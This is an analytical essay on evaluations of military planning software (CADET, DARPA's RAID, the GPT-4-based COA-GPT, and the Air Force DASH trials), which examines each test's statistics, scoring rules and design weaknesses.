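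This produced ten plans, five from officers and five from CADET. Judges might be prejudiced for or against computers, so the researchers prepared each plan in two styles. They left one version of each human matrix in the staff's own wording, and standardised the terms and corrected the spelling in the other to make it look computer-generated. They also left one version of each CADET matrix unchanged, and added spelling mistakes and inconsistent abbreviations to the other to make it look human-made. This gave 20 packages in four series of five, each package containing a sketch, a statement, a matrix and a questionnaire.

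The nine judges were majors, lieutenant colonels and colonels from the Army and the Marines, most still serving. Each graded four randomly assigned packages, no two from the same scenario. The judges gave each package one grade from 1 to 10 for correctness and feasibility and another for completeness and thoroughness. The instructions defined a 5 as typical quality at the time. The judges also rated each plan against typical Army work, from "much worse" to "much better".

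This was a careful design for its time. The judges were senior, the assignment was random, and the developers did not adjust CADET's rules to suit the five scenarios.

### The grades

CADET's plans averaged 4.2 and the officers' plans 4.4. The standard deviation was about 2.0, so roughly two-thirds of the grades would fall within two points of the average. Ground and colleagues report that CADET had the higher average in two scenarios, the officers had it in two, and they tied in one. Kott and colleagues call the overall difference statistically insignificant and conclude that CADET works far faster than a staff "without loss of quality".

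They do not publish a margin of error for the difference, but their figures allow a rough one. Nine judges with four packages each make 36 reviews, or about 18 for each side. The standard error of the difference between the two averages is then

2.0 × √(1/18 + 1/18) ≈ 0.67

and the 95 per cent interval is about twice that on either side, or plus or minus 1.3 points. CADET's average was 0.2 lower, so the grades are compatible with anything from CADET being 1.5 points worse than the officers to its being 1.1 points better. If the officers' plans really deserve their 4.4, CADET's could deserve a 2.9 or a 5.5.

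Even this interval is probably too narrow as a guide to other battles, because it treats the 36 reviews as independent, although they came from only nine judges and ten plans. For predicting how CADET would do on a sixth scenario, the sample is only five. If the two sides were equally good and draws were impossible, one of them would win all five scenarios by chance one time in 16. Even five wins out of five would therefore have missed the usual one-in-20 standard for significance, and the actual result of two wins each and a draw is very weak evidence.

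### No significant difference is not shown equality

A significance test measures how surprising the data would be if two things were equal. Very surprising data count against equality, but a small or noisy study produces unsurprising data whether or not a difference exists, so such data don't support equality. Halsey (2025), in *Saying ‘no’ with confidence*, explains to biologists that a conventional test can provide evidence only against the assumption of no effect. According to *Beyond “Non-Significant” Results*, researchers keep treating non-significant results as evidence of equality despite repeated warnings, perhaps partly because they often do need to show that a difference is negligible. Kott and colleagues needed to show this too.

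A significant difference is harder to find in a smaller study. With two reviews per side and the same spread of grades, a gap of almost four points would not have been significant. Kott and colleagues had 18 reviews per side. If CADET's plans were truly one point worse, a test of that size would have detected the difference only about three times in ten.

Equivalence testing puts the burden of proof on the claim that two things are equivalent. Lakens (2017) describes the usual procedure in *Equivalence Tests*. Researchers first state the smallest difference that would matter, then run two one-sided tests to reject a difference that large, one in each direction. They may call the two things equivalent for practical purposes only if both tests succeed.

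A faster tool needs to pass only one of these tests, since it isn't a problem if its plans are better. Medical researchers call a trial that uses only that test a non-inferiority trial. *Equivalence and non-inferiority trials in the evaluation of non-pharmacological interventions* gives the example of a simpler surgical procedure that an investigator expects to work about as well as the standard one. CADET is similar, because an officer might accept a slightly worse plan to save hours.

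The one-sided test, applied to the published grades, rules out CADET being more than about 1.3 points worse. CADET would therefore pass if the largest acceptable loss was 1.5 points and fail if it was one point. Kott and colleagues set no limit on acceptable loss, and it would have been hard to choose one because they defined only the grade of 5, and nobody knows how many casualties or hours of delay separate a plan graded 4 from one graded 3.

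The result is still useful. Some of the officers interviewed expected automated plans to be simplistic, and the test would almost certainly have shown it if CADET's plans had been three points worse on average. Ground and colleagues' more modest claim, that such a tool may provide "an 80% solution" in a fraction of the time, fits the evidence better. If the 80% referred to grades, it would be 3.5 against the officers' 4.4, which is well inside the interval.

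A larger version of the test would have been feasible. If the two kinds of plan are equally good and grades vary as much as they did in the original test, about 50 reviews of each kind, or 25 judges reading four packages each, would give an 80 per cent chance of ruling out a one-point disadvantage for CADET's plans. Letting each judge grade both plans for the same scenario might reduce the number of reviews needed, because a harsh judge or a difficult scenario would then affect both kinds equally. Kott and colleagues deliberately avoided this because direct comparison can introduce other biases. CADET's matrices were also much more detailed than the officers', so a judge who saw both might have guessed which was CADET's.

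### What the restyling did

Kott and colleagues also report averages for the undisguised plans alone, where CADET scored 4.4 and the officers 3.9, a difference they note is still small. They do not give separate averages for the disguised plans. If each series had the same number of reviews, the officers' overall average of 4.4 is halfway between their averages for the two series, so their disguised plans must have averaged about 4.9.

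| | Human-looking style | Machine-looking style | Both styles |
|---|---|---|---|
| Officers' plans | 3.9 | 4.9 (inferred) | 4.4 |
| CADET's plans | 4.0 (inferred) | 4.4 | 4.2 |

The inferred figures fit the published range for the four series, 3.9 to 5.0, allowing for rounding.

The officers' plans scored about a point higher when the researchers tidied them up, and CADET's scored 0.4 lower when the researchers added spelling mistakes. Averaged over tidy and untidy versions, the officers' and CADET's scores differed by only 0.2. CADET's lead among the undisguised plans therefore comes from comparing its tidy matrices with the officers' untidy ones. Among the tidy matrices the officers lead by about 0.5, and among the untidy ones CADET leads by about 0.1.

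Kott and colleagues found no bias against plans that looked computerised, and these figures are consistent with that. Plans with that neater look scored about a point higher, but the difference could easily be chance, because each series had only about nine reviews and the margin of error on the difference between two series is about two points.

Either explanation is a problem for the test. The tidied matrices contained the same plans as the originals, with the same tasks at the same times. If neatness raised their grades, the judges were partly grading presentation. If chance raised them, then chance can produce a gap of a whole point between two sets of identical plans, and a gap of 0.2 between sets of different plans is almost no evidence that one set is better.

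### Whether the judges could recognise a bad plan

Two averages will also be similar if the judges cannot tell good plans from bad ones, and Kott and colleagues did not check whether they could. They report that judges differed significantly in their opinions of the same plan. The 36 reviews covered 20 packages, an average of fewer than two each, which is too few to tell whether a low score reflects a weak plan or a strict judge.

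A test of another planning tool from the period did check whether graders would notice a flawed answer. *Weasel*, by Hayes, Larson and Ravinder, describes a program that lists the courses of action an enemy might take. Eighteen Army and Air Force personnel worked through three scenarios, and two evaluators with Army experience graded every set of answers, including the software's, from 1 to 10. In one scenario, the software's answer was known to be flawed because it left out every arrangement in which the enemy covers all the approaches. The evaluators gave it a very poor grade. The two evaluators' grades correlated at 0.90 to 0.99, depending on the scenario.

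Weasel's answers were easier to grade than a brigade's plan because they were simple layouts of enemy units on a small grid, and an evaluator could notice if one was missing. Evaluators can't be expected to agree as closely about several hundred interlocking tasks. But Kott and colleagues could still have borrowed the idea of including a known flaw by adding a few packages with serious mistakes, such as guns assigned to targets beyond their range or an assault that starts before the bridge is ready. The similar grades for CADET and the officers would be much stronger evidence of similar quality if the judges had given those flawed plans a 2, and very weak evidence if they had given them a 4.

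Some judges did react to one visible difference, the size and detail of CADET's matrices, which they strongly disliked. Their comments suggest they thought staff officers had wasted time on the matrices, so the disguise evidently worked on these judges. Kott and colleagues reply that the software could easily show less detail, and that this alone might raise CADET's grades. They may be right, but they did not try it, and the judges were also grading completeness, so showing less might have lowered the grades.

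### What the test left out

CADET and the staffs received the same sketches and statements, all drawn up by people, and the judges saw these outlines in each package. This was a sensible way to isolate CADET's work, but it also made the two sets of plans more alike. The quality of the shared concept would raise or lower both grades together. The test does not measure how well software creates the concept itself.

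In a few scenarios the original statement was missing, so the researchers reconstructed it from the sketch and from the matrix that the human staff had produced. Any decision carried over from the matrix would have given CADET part of the officers' answer. Kott and colleagues do not say how many statements they rebuilt or how much detail they took from the matrices.

The judges also never saw CADET's unedited output. Kott and colleagues argue that the edited plan is the right one to grade because the tool is meant to work with an officer. That is reasonable if readers take the 4.2 as a grade for CADET plus an experienced officer. The number of changes is a poor measure of their importance. In a matrix of 400 entries, 2 to 3 per cent is about ten changes, enough to remove an impossible river crossing. The staffs' plans were edited only for spelling. Grading CADET's matrices before and after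 the edits would have shown how much the officer contributed.

None of the plans was tested against an opponent, so judges could miss a wrong prediction of the enemy's reaction, especially judges who had learned the same doctrine as the experts behind CADET's rules. The three grades also didn't measure whether an enemy could have predicted the plan, although Kott and colleagues say the experiment addressed this among other concerns.

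The standard that CADET matched was not especially high. The officers' plans came from training exercises and averaged 4.4, somewhat below the 5 that stood for typical work. The judges may have been strict, or a matrix may look worse without the staff there to explain it. An average can also hide a very bad plan, since four plans graded 5 and one graded 1 also average 4.2. Kott and colleagues do not publish the grades for individual plans.

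### The saving in time

The evidence that CADET is faster is much stronger than the evidence that its plans are as good. Each CADET plan took less than two minutes of computing and about 20 minutes of review, or roughly 0.4 person-hours. Kott and colleagues estimate that the staffs spent about 16 person-hours per plan, which makes CADET about 40 times faster. Their description of this as "almost two orders of magnitude", or nearly a hundredfold, somewhat overstates the difference.

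The 16 hours are an estimate, because the researchers had no records of the original sessions. They relied on people who had taken part in or watched similar exercises, who said the work usually took four or five officers three to four hours. CADET's 0.4 hours exclude the time needed to enter the outline. Kott and colleagues say that in a digital headquarters the outline would reach the planners in digital form.

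Someone still has to draw the outline that CADET works from. Rasch and colleagues found in their Army trial that entering an outline in software may take as long as drawing it by hand, and that the time is saved later, when the software produces the detailed plan. But a staff has to draw an outline either way, so using software may add little work. Even on assumptions unfavourable to CADET, with 12 person-hours for the staff and a full hour of data entry for the tool, CADET would need less than an eighth of the staff's effort.

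A commander may care more about elapsed time than person-hours. Excluding data entry, planning takes a little over 20 minutes instead of three to four hours, about a tenfold reduction.

### The Leavenworth trial

The blind test compared finished documents. In an earlier trial, which the Army funded in the 2000 fiscal year, Rasch and colleagues watched officers at Fort Leavenworth, Kansas, use CADET as part of a larger set of tools. Kott and colleagues later described the trial as a comparison of two teams of eight, but Rasch and colleagues originally reported eight officers in two groups of four.

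The officers were majors and lieutenant colonels with 11 to 23 years of service and no technical background. They spent four hours of the first day learning the software, and the organisers then divided them into two groups of roughly equal tactical and technical skill. On the second day both groups planned the same operation, one by hand and one with the software. On the third day they swapped methods and worked on a new scenario of similar difficulty. On both planning days, each group had to deliver three outlines and a full synchronization matrix for its preferred outline, with no time limit.

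Swapping the groups was a good precaution, because otherwise one strong group could have decided the result, but it also caused problems. By the third day the members of each group had learned to work together, and the officers who had planned by hand on the second day had to remember how to use the software after two days away from it. Rasch and colleagues list these difficulties and claim no statistical relevance for their results, which consist of two matrices made by hand and two made with the software.

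Rasch and colleagues judged the software-assisted plans comparable to the others, partly because the courses of action from both groups led to roughly the same estimates of friendly losses and of the time needed to complete the mission. This is weak evidence. The estimates came from wargaming the plans, either by hand or in the software itself, and CADET's loss formula responds only mildly to large changes in the balance of forces, so two quite different plans could easily produce similar losses. No independent judges graded the plans blind, though Rasch and colleagues cite the later test by Kott and colleagues as confirmation.

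The officers edited about 10 to 15 per cent of the entries in the automatically produced matrix. Rasch and colleagues infer that the officers agreed with the overwhelming majority of the plan, but an officer may also leave an entry alone because he or she hasn't checked it. The retired officer in the blind test changed only 2 to 3 per cent, so the officers who had drawn the outline themselves apparently wanted several times as many changes. The scenarios and perhaps the software also differed, but the comparison gives reason to doubt that the blind test's light editing is typical of real use.

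Rasch and colleagues also wanted to learn whether such tools would make officers rely on set procedures and numbers at the expense of intuition. They found no sign of formulaic plans, and they suggest that a fast tool could make staffs more creative.

The trial did not measure whether faster planning leads officers to consider more unusual plans, though this is plausible. A staff that needs hours to work out one course of action will probably choose a safe one, whereas a staff that needs 20 minutes has time to test a strange one and discard it. Both groups had to deliver three outlines, and Rasch and colleagues report neither how many ideas each group considered nor how different those ideas were. A fast tool could also have the opposite effect, if officers learn which kinds of outline the software handles smoothly and start to draw those. Three days would be too short for such a habit to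 form.

The trial found no evidence that the software makes plans more predictable, but nobody in it tried to predict a plan, so this finding has the same weakness as the claim of equal quality. Similarities between plans would also be hard to detect in six assisted outlines from two groups. They would appear, if at all, when dozens of staffs used the same rules and an enemy could study the results.

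A direct test would be fairly easy to run. Researchers could give intelligence officers the map and forces for a scenario, along with several earlier plans from the same source, and ask them to forecast where the next plan puts its guns, supply routes and main attack. If the officers forecast the software-assisted plans more accurately than the handmade ones, the critics were right. The forecasts should cover the details as well as the concept.

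## Tests against a live opponent

A judge who grades a synchronization matrix on paper sees only the enemy moves included in the plan. In a live wargame, people play the enemy and try to make the plan fail. If they do something the plan did not account for, the friendly side loses soldiers in the simulation and its score drops. CADET's plans looked to its judges as if they accounted for the enemy's actions, but that impression would not raise a plan's score in a live wargame.

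A live game has drawbacks as a test too. Luck in the shooting can decide a single battle. The commander also changes the plan as the fight develops, so the score measures the commander, the plan and the software together. A good commander can win with a bad plan. Researchers therefore need many games or carefully matched ones.

RAID (Real-time Adversarial Intelligence and Decision-making) took this approach. Kott ran the programme at DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, from 2004 to 2008. Kott and Ownby (2005), in *Tools for Real-Time Anticipation of Enemy Actions in Tactical Ground Operations*, present it as an answer to the weaknesses of planners such as CADET, which did not search ahead or consider deception. RAID advised a company commander during a fight in a city and predicted where small groups of enemy fighters would go, at first over the next 30 minutes, whereas CADET detailed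 a brigade's plan before a battle. RAID's results are therefore only indirect evidence about brigade plans, but they show how well software can predict the actions of people who are trying to win.

### How RAID searched for enemy moves

Ownby and Kott (2006), in *Reading the Mind of the Enemy*, put the search space of a first-phase battle at about 10 to the power 10,700, far more than any computer could examine. RAID reduced the problem with Linguistic Geometry, a method developed by Boris Stilman. It builds chains of moves around particular goals, and so avoids working through every possible position. The procedure runs roughly as follows:

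1. Take one friendly unit and one goal, and construct several sequences of moves by which the unit could reach the goal.
2. Construct the enemy countermoves that could stop each sequence.
3. Construct the friendly counteractions to those countermoves, and continue in the same way.
4. Group the sequences into clusters, then repeat the process for the other units and goals.
5. Search among the clusters for the best moves for both sides.

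Suppose a friendly team has to reach a school, either along a street or through a courtyard. An enemy team two blocks away could get to a window above the street in time to fire, but could not reach the courtyard. A friendly machine gun could fire at the window, which would make the street usable again. All of this belongs in one cluster. An enemy team on the far side of the city is not included because it is too distant to affect the trip. There are far fewer clusters than individual moves, so searching them is fast. RAID took two minutes on average to produce a prediction, and never more than five.

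Unlike CADET, RAID works out enemy reactions from positions, weapon ranges and terrain, so it can discard those that the friendly force could easily counter. It also needs no large library of doctrine. But its search is not exhaustive. Kott and Ownby call the programme's game-theoretic methods "approximate", and RAID will miss the best enemy move if that move lies outside the chains it constructs.

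Because each side's best move depends on the other's, RAID had to work out good friendly moves to predict enemy ones. It showed the friendly moves to the commander as recommendations. The developers called these recommendations a by-product, but they matter a great deal for interpreting the tests.

### Intent and deception

A game search finds what a capable enemy ought to do, but real fighters may be frightened, angry or badly led, so a separate part of RAID estimated their state of mind. It used a Bayesian network, a model that links variables by probabilities and updates them as evidence arrives, to connect a team's actions with its likely emotions, desires and goals. The program then ran many simulated copies of each fighter, called ghosts. It refined its estimate using the team's past behaviour and ran the ghosts forward to predict what the team might do next.

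In one game, RAID labelled an enemy team on the friendly flank "cowardly". The commander left the flank exposed and kept advancing, and the team never attacked. Ownby and Kott report that the human staff generally identified the same demoralised teams as RAID, but 10 to 15 minutes later, which is a long delay in a two-hour battle. This advantage may not carry over to real fighters, because the organisers had told certain enemy players which emotions to act out, and people following such orders probably behave more consistently than people who feel those emotions.

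The deception module looked for decoys, hidden units and feints, which are moves meant to distract from the real attack. It combined the friendly force's observations with estimates of what the enemy would lose by attempting a deception and gain if it worked. For example, if one enemy team moves openly towards the school while three others could reach a clinic, a feint at the school would lose the enemy little and might leave the clinic undefended, so the module should flag the open movement as a possible feint.

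The enemy players attempted nine feints in the first-phase experiments. RAID identified four and the staff three, a difference that Ownby and Kott say is not statistically significant. They do not report the number of false alarms. Four out of nine is hard to judge without it, because software that called every enemy movement a feint would have identified all nine.

### Two definitions of validation

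*Approaches to Validation of Information Fusion Systems* (Kott and Milks, 2016) compares two standards for judging whether such software works. Both use S for the true state of the battlefield, such as where the enemy teams are, and S′ for the software's estimate of it.

The usual definition compares the estimate with the truth. The software is valid if its error is likely to stay below a fixed limit δ:

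P(|S − S′| < δ) > θ

Here θ is the lowest acceptable probability. A commander might want at least a 90 per cent chance that the error is under 100 metres.

Kott and Milks find this unsatisfactory because the error depends on more than the software. Suppose that RAID misses by 40 metres against an enemy that hides badly and by 120 metres against one that hides well. With a limit of 100 metres, the same program passes in one battle and fails in the other. They therefore propose comparing the software with an accepted standard, such as human experts, whose estimate is S″:

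P(|S − S′| ≤ |S − S″|) > θ

Comparing RAID with experts removes much of the effect of the enemy's skill and of poor reporting, because a skilful enemy and poor reports make the task harder for the experts too. If experts miss by 70 metres against the clumsy enemy and by 180 metres against the skilful one, RAID is more accurate than they are in both cases.

Kott and Milks also argue that the gap between the two errors stays nearly constant however good the enemy's deception is. They can prove this only by assuming that the software and the experts always produce nearly the same estimate. If that were true, neither could be much better than the other, which RAID's results contradict. A deception might also fool the software but not the experts, or the reverse. So a system that beats experts against one kind of deception still has to be tested against others.

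The comparison with experts can also hide poor performance. If the experts miss by 400 metres and the software by 350, the software is valid under this definition, even though both estimates are too inaccurate to show a commander which street to avoid. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer (2015), in *Kinetic and Cyber*, give reasons to think that RAID's human competitors were a weak standard in some games. The staff often fitted the enemy to a pattern they had learned earlier and then discounted evidence against it, which led to gross errors against an inventive opponent. Their estimates also tended to be worse in games where they conferred more, though hard battles could explain both the conferring and the errors.

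Staff officers elsewhere may be no better at predicting an enemy. In Kott's *DARPA's Raiding the (Enemy's) Mind* (2008), a retired colonel who had commanded the opposing force at the Army's National Training Center says that visiting units could rarely predict its positions or intentions. If the software predicts better than such a staff, it is the better choice for a commander who must rely on one or the other. But a commander deciding whether to commit two battalions on the basis of the prediction also needs to know how large its error is. A good evaluation should therefore report both the comparison with experts and the error in metres.

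### The wargames of 2005

DARPA held two experiments in 2005, each producing nine usable pairs of games. Both games in a pair had the same mission and starting positions. In one game, four experienced staff, two for operations and two for intelligence, helped the friendly commander, and in the other RAID replaced them. The same commander played both games, several days apart, and the order varied so that practice would not consistently favour either RAID or the staff.

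The friendly force had five Stryker armoured vehicles and 18 teams of four soldiers. It fought 20 teams of three insurgents in one square kilometre of a simulated city. Missions included defending buildings, attacking an objective and withdrawing to a meeting point. Five experienced wargamers played the insurgents and could use any tactics they liked. Nobody told them whether they were facing RAID or the staff, and in interviews afterwards they could not tell.

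The score combined mission progress, enemy losses, friendly losses, harm to civilians and other factors. The April averages below come from the scores Kott and Ownby published for each pair.

| | April 2005 | Second experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Average score with RAID | 82.0 | 75.5 |
| Average score with the staff | 79.2 | 72.3 |
| Pairs in which RAID scored higher | 6 of 9 | 5 of 9 (inferred from the total of 11) |
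| Standard deviation | 5.2 | 10 |
| Stated significance | 92.6% | 81% |

RAID did even better at predicting movements. On average, the staff's predictions of where enemy teams would be were off by about twice as far as RAID's. In some games, RAID predicted the paths of 19 of the 20 teams to within one building. For example, a team might pass to the left of a building when RAID had predicted the right.

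These results are less impressive than they look because both sides could see every unit on the battlefield throughout. Ownby and Kott say they chose this to keep the problem manageable for immature software. But it removed the uncertainty that dominates real fighting and left a task that suits a computer, keeping track of 43 moving units at once. The staff and players noticed that RAID never lost track of a team and did not neglect the rest of the battle when one dramatic event occurred.

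The commanders also had to follow RAID's general recommendations and could deviate only as far as was needed to carry them out. This was reasonable, since the researchers would have learned nothing about RAID from a commander who ignored it and won. But because of this rule, the scores do not show how much the predictions helped by themselves. RAID might have scored well because it chose good friendly moves, and commanders said afterwards that its detailed advice on timing had helped them. The scores also do not show whether officers can recognise and reject bad advice, because the rules largely prevented them from trying.

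### What 11 wins out of 18 can show

Ownby and Kott write that there is "statistically significant evidence" that RAID's predictions are as accurate and effective as the staff's, and on average more effective. A simple check is the sign test, which ignores the size of each win and counts only who won. If RAID and the staff were equally good, RAID would win each pair with probability one half, like a coin toss. The chance of winning 11 or more pairs out of 18 is then

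(31,824 + 18,564 + 8,568 + 3,060 + 816 + 153 + 18 + 1) ÷ 262,144 ≈ 0.24

The top line counts the ways to win 11, 12 and so on up to 18 pairs, and 262,144 is the number of possible sequences of 18 results. If the two sides were equally good, RAID would do at least this well about one time in four. To meet the usual standard of one in 20, RAID would have needed 13 wins.

The sign test ignores the size of the score differences, so the scores matter too. The second experiment's stated significance of 81 per cent means that, if there were no real difference, a lead at least that large would have a 19 per cent chance of occurring. For April's 92.6 per cent, the chance is about 7 per cent. Neither result reaches the usual 95 per cent significance threshold. Much of the April lead comes from two games, which RAID won by 9.7 and 11.9 points. Its average lead in the other seven pairs was half a point.

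The claim that RAID was as good as the staff holds up better. The published significance of the second experiment is consistent with a standard deviation of 10 points for the differences within pairs. Across all 18 pairs, RAID led by an average of 3.0 points, and that standard deviation gives a 95 per cent interval from about 1 point behind to 7 points ahead. The games therefore rule out, at that level of confidence, that RAID was much more than a point worse than the staff. This is considerably stronger than the evidence from CADET's grades. It is also the result the programme wanted, since its goal for each phase was for a small staff with RAID to score as high as a large staff without it, and RAID took the place of four people.

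The researchers excluded a few pairs because something had contaminated the comparison, but they do not say how many or whether they knew the scores when they decided. With only 18 pairs left, two or three exclusions could change the result. If the same four people staffed every game, the results compare RAID with one staff rather than with staffs in general. Nobody has said how many casualties a point represents.

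The experiments were small because live games are slow. If RAID's true advantage were 3 points and the scores varied as much as they did in 2005, researchers would need about 40 pairs of games for an 80 per cent chance of a significant result. Kott and Milks report two or three games a day, so the 80 games would take five to eight working weeks, compared with about two for the experiments themselves.

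Hiding RAID from the enemy players made the comparison fair by stopping them from trying harder against one side. But it also stopped them from learning the software's habits and exploiting them, as a real enemy would try to do over a long war. Kott and Milks warn that an enemy who shows some things and hides others can steer the software towards a wrong conclusion that the enemy can partly predict, and that relying on it could be catastrophic. In a harder test, the enemy players would have had their own copy of RAID between games so that they could look for ways to fool it.

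### Finding a hidden enemy

In later games, the friendly side no longer had a perfect view of the battlefield. It knew the position of only 20 to 25 per cent of the enemy force at the start, and then relied on reports from its soldiers and sensors. The researchers compared how well RAID and the staff estimated where the enemy was at that moment, which is a different task from predicting where it would go next.

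The score they used adapts circular error probable, a measure of weapon accuracy. It is the smallest radius at which equal circles around all the estimated enemy positions together contain half of the actual enemy force. A smaller score is better.

Sixty per cent of RAID's estimates had a radius of 76 metres or less, while the same share of the staff's had a radius of 115 metres or less. The radius was 50 metres or less for 33.9 per cent of RAID's estimates, compared with 9.6 per cent of the staff's. In a city, a difference of 39 metres can easily separate one block from the next. Kott, Buchler and Schaefer also found that commanders with more accurate estimates got better results in battle, so the accuracy seems to have been useful.

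The measure has a serious weakness, which Kott and Milks admit. It counts only the half of the enemy force that is easiest to cover, and they say that requiring 60 per cent could lead to quite different conclusions. An estimate that placed ten of 20 enemy teams within 50 metres and missed the other ten by half a kilometre would score 50. One that placed all 20 within 80 metres would score 80, which is worse, although most commanders would much prefer it because the ten teams missed by the first estimate could be waiting in ambush.

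As Kott and Milks describe it, the measure also does not penalize false positions. Marking 40 possible hiding places for 20 teams would tend to lower the radius, because more circles cover more ground, but it would also send soldiers to search empty buildings. There is no sign that RAID gained its lead this way, but a count of false positions would have shown whether it did.

The comparison was also looser than the researchers' formula suggests. The formula requires the software and the experts to estimate the same battle from the same reports, but the staff and RAID worked in separate groups of games. The researchers judged the games to be roughly comparable and assigned them to the groups at random. They could have made the comparison exact by feeding the reports from the staff's games into RAID afterwards. RAID also logged a position for every minute, while the staff filed new estimates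 only about every 15 minutes. If the researchers scored any staff estimate after the enemy had moved, the staff would have looked less accurate than it was.

The lead is large enough that it would probably remain after some of these corrections. It is evidence that software can locate hidden fighters about as well as a small staff can, and perhaps better, but not that software can foresee a surprise.

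### What became of RAID

In August 2007, soldiers tried RAID during a field exercise at Fort Dix, New Jersey. A company commander and subordinates used it in a command vehicle, and the battalion staff used it at a workstation. In a typical mission, RAID responded to dozens of requests with estimates of likely ambushes, roadside bombs and escape routes. Kott describes the soldiers' feedback as encouraging but does not report how many estimates were right. The Army then planned to build parts of RAID into its main intelligence system, the Distributed Common Ground System.

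*DARPA's Impact on AI* (2020), a history that DARPA supported, reports that teams with RAID significantly outscored teams without it, by about 10 per cent in most cases. The lead in 2005 was about 4 per cent. The history describes larger forces than those of 2005, so its figure probably comes from later games, but it gives no scores or significance test that would allow a comparison.

A descendant called LG-RAID later became part of Pioneer, a wargaming system for the US Marine Corps. *BAE System's prototype selected for U.S. Marine Corps Wargaming and Analysis Center* (BAE Systems, 2021) calls LG-RAID an "AI centerpiece" of the design. The Marine Corps has since cancelled its efforts to field the "original materiel solution", presumably Pioneer, according to *Wargaming Capability (WGC) Program Overview* (Taylor, 2026). Taylor, who manages the programme, gives no reason, so the cancellation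 is not evidence that the predictions were poor. The Corps is now looking for affordable, mature software and expects to decide on an initial version between January and March 2027. It also requires access to the data inside the models so that it can validate them itself.

People also play against software in the George Mason University game and the Marine Corps' Mindgame tournament, but the software acts as the enemy instead of advising a commander, so neither repeats RAID's comparison. Mindgame's win rate should show whether service members can beat a program that searches for damaging moves. To learn whether such a program also gives good advice, the Corps would have to let the same officers fight matched battles with and without its help, against human opponents trying to win.

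## Language-model planners and the scoring of viable plans

COA-GPT, a planner that the US Army Research Laboratory built on OpenAI's GPT-4, has been tested against a simulated enemy but not a human one. *COA-GPT* (Goecks and Waytowich, 2024) includes the full prompt and the test results. GPT-4 is far weaker than the models of late 2026, so the scores now matter less than the planner's design and the test method.

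### From prompt to orders

COA-GPT gets all its information about a particular battle from the prompt. Standing instructions give the model the role of a commander's assistant and limit it to two orders: move a unit to a point, attacking anything it meets on the way, or engage one named enemy unit. The only doctrine in the prompt is three short entries that list the forms of manoeuvre, the offensive tasks and the defensive tasks. The officer then supplies the mission, the terrain (a river with four bridges, each with coordinates) and a list of all units on both sides with their types and positions. One version also accepts a map image.

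The model writes its plans in JSON, a structured text format that software can read. Each plan has a name, a short description of the strategy and one order for every friendly unit. A program converts the orders into commands for a simulator. The officer sees the orders as arrows on a map and can type corrections, which the model uses to write a new version. Once the officer approves a plan, the system simulates it several times and reports the score and the losses on both sides.

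The model must also explain in the description why its plan is feasible, acceptable, suitable and different from the others. These tests come from military doctrine, but no separate program checks the model's explanation before the simulation.

Even the format leaves room for mistakes. In the prompt's sample answer, one order uses a command other than the two permitted, and an aviation unit's entry contains an order addressed to an infantry unit. Goecks and Waytowich do not report any resulting errors, and a simple checker would catch such mistakes.

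### A test against a scripted enemy

The test used a modified version of the strategy game StarCraft II. Sixteen friendly units had to cross the river, destroy 17 enemy units and take an objective on the far side. The game's built-in program controlled the enemy. The enemy's ground units went to fixed positions near the crossings and fired at whatever came into range, while its aircraft flew a fixed patrol. A plan earned 10 points for each friendly unit that crossed a bridge and each enemy unit destroyed. It lost 10 points for each friendly unit destroyed and each retreat over a bridge.

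Goecks and Waytowich had every version of COA-GPT write five plans and ran each plan ten times. The best version scored 3.4 per cent less on average than a human expert who played the scenario 15 times, but it outscored programs that had learned the scenario by trial and error, one of them over 112,000 simulated battles. However, COA-GPT lost more units than the expert or those programs.

The expert had a large advantage, because he or she steered the units with a mouse and keyboard throughout the battle, while COA-GPT gave each unit one order at the start and could not change it. Given that, finishing 3.4 per cent behind is a respectable result. But the scoring was lenient about losses. The points for crossing a bridge cancel the penalty for losing the unit, so a plan can sacrifice units on the far bank and score no worse than if they had never crossed. If each of them destroys one enemy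 unit first, the plan scores higher.

The sample is also small. The researchers ran each version 50 times, but in effect they tested only five plans per version in a single scenario. StarCraft II is mostly deterministic, so repeated runs of one plan give similar results, and the researchers attribute the variation in scores to differences between the plans.

The "commander feedback" consisted of two fixed instructions that the researchers applied to every plan. One was for both aviation units to attack the enemy's aircraft. The other was for the scout to go to one bridge and the remaining ground forces to move in two groups towards the enemy's artillery. Scores rose and varied less after each instruction. This is good evidence that the model could follow a commander's wishes, but people who knew the scenario supplied the tactical ideas, so part of the final score is due to them.

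The enemy never adapted to any of these plans. Goecks and Waytowich describe it as simplistic and list a more dynamic enemy as future work. A plan that beats a fixed defence has been tested against only one predicted reaction, and here that reaction was certain to occur.

The Army took COA-GPT to its largest experiment, Project Convergence Capstone 6, at Fort Irwin, California, in July 2026. The Army Research Laboratory's *Army data researchers reshape Soldier-AI collaboration to strengthen, accelerate battlefield planning* (2026) describes COA-GPT as an experimental testbed with components that researchers can swap. Leaders can now show the software what they want by drawing on a shared map, which is closer to the sketch that staffs already use. The laboratory says the platform could cut planning from days or hours to seconds, but its article, published during the exercise, includes no performance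 results.

### The first two Air Force trials

The US Air Force's DASH trials (Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming) produced the most widely reported recent comparison of planning software with people. In each trial, several companies and a team of military programmers spend up to two weeks in Las Vegas writing software for one narrow kind of decision. Air battle managers, who direct aircraft and other forces during a fight, then try the software in a simulation.

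According to SIGNAL Media's *Navigating ‘Human-in-the-Loop’ and ‘Human-on-the-Loop’*, the companies in DASH could design their tools however they liked, so DASH is not specifically a test of language models. Some probably used language models, since the organisers talk about the errors such models make, but the Air Force has not named the companies or described their software.

The Air Force's DASH-1 experiment, in April 2025, concerned choosing possible actions towards something on the battlefield, such as striking, rescuing or resupplying it. US and Canadian crews first worked through a scenario without the new tools, then a similar one with them. An official account, *Air Force DASH sprint pioneers human-machine teaming for faster battle management decisions* (Henley, 2025), reports that average decision time fell sevenfold. The software responded to more than twice as many problems as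 the crews alone and produced three times as many valid solutions, with errors "on par with human error". Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment* notes that these figures came from the Air Force's initial analysis.

Because the crews always used the tools second, some of the gain could come from practice. RAID's researchers varied the order of their games to avoid this problem. Practice alone is very unlikely to make a crew seven times faster, so the tools very probably did save time. The claim about errors is harder to interpret because Henley gives no error rate for either side. If the rates were equal and the software produced three times as many valid solutions, it would also have produced three times as many invalid ones.

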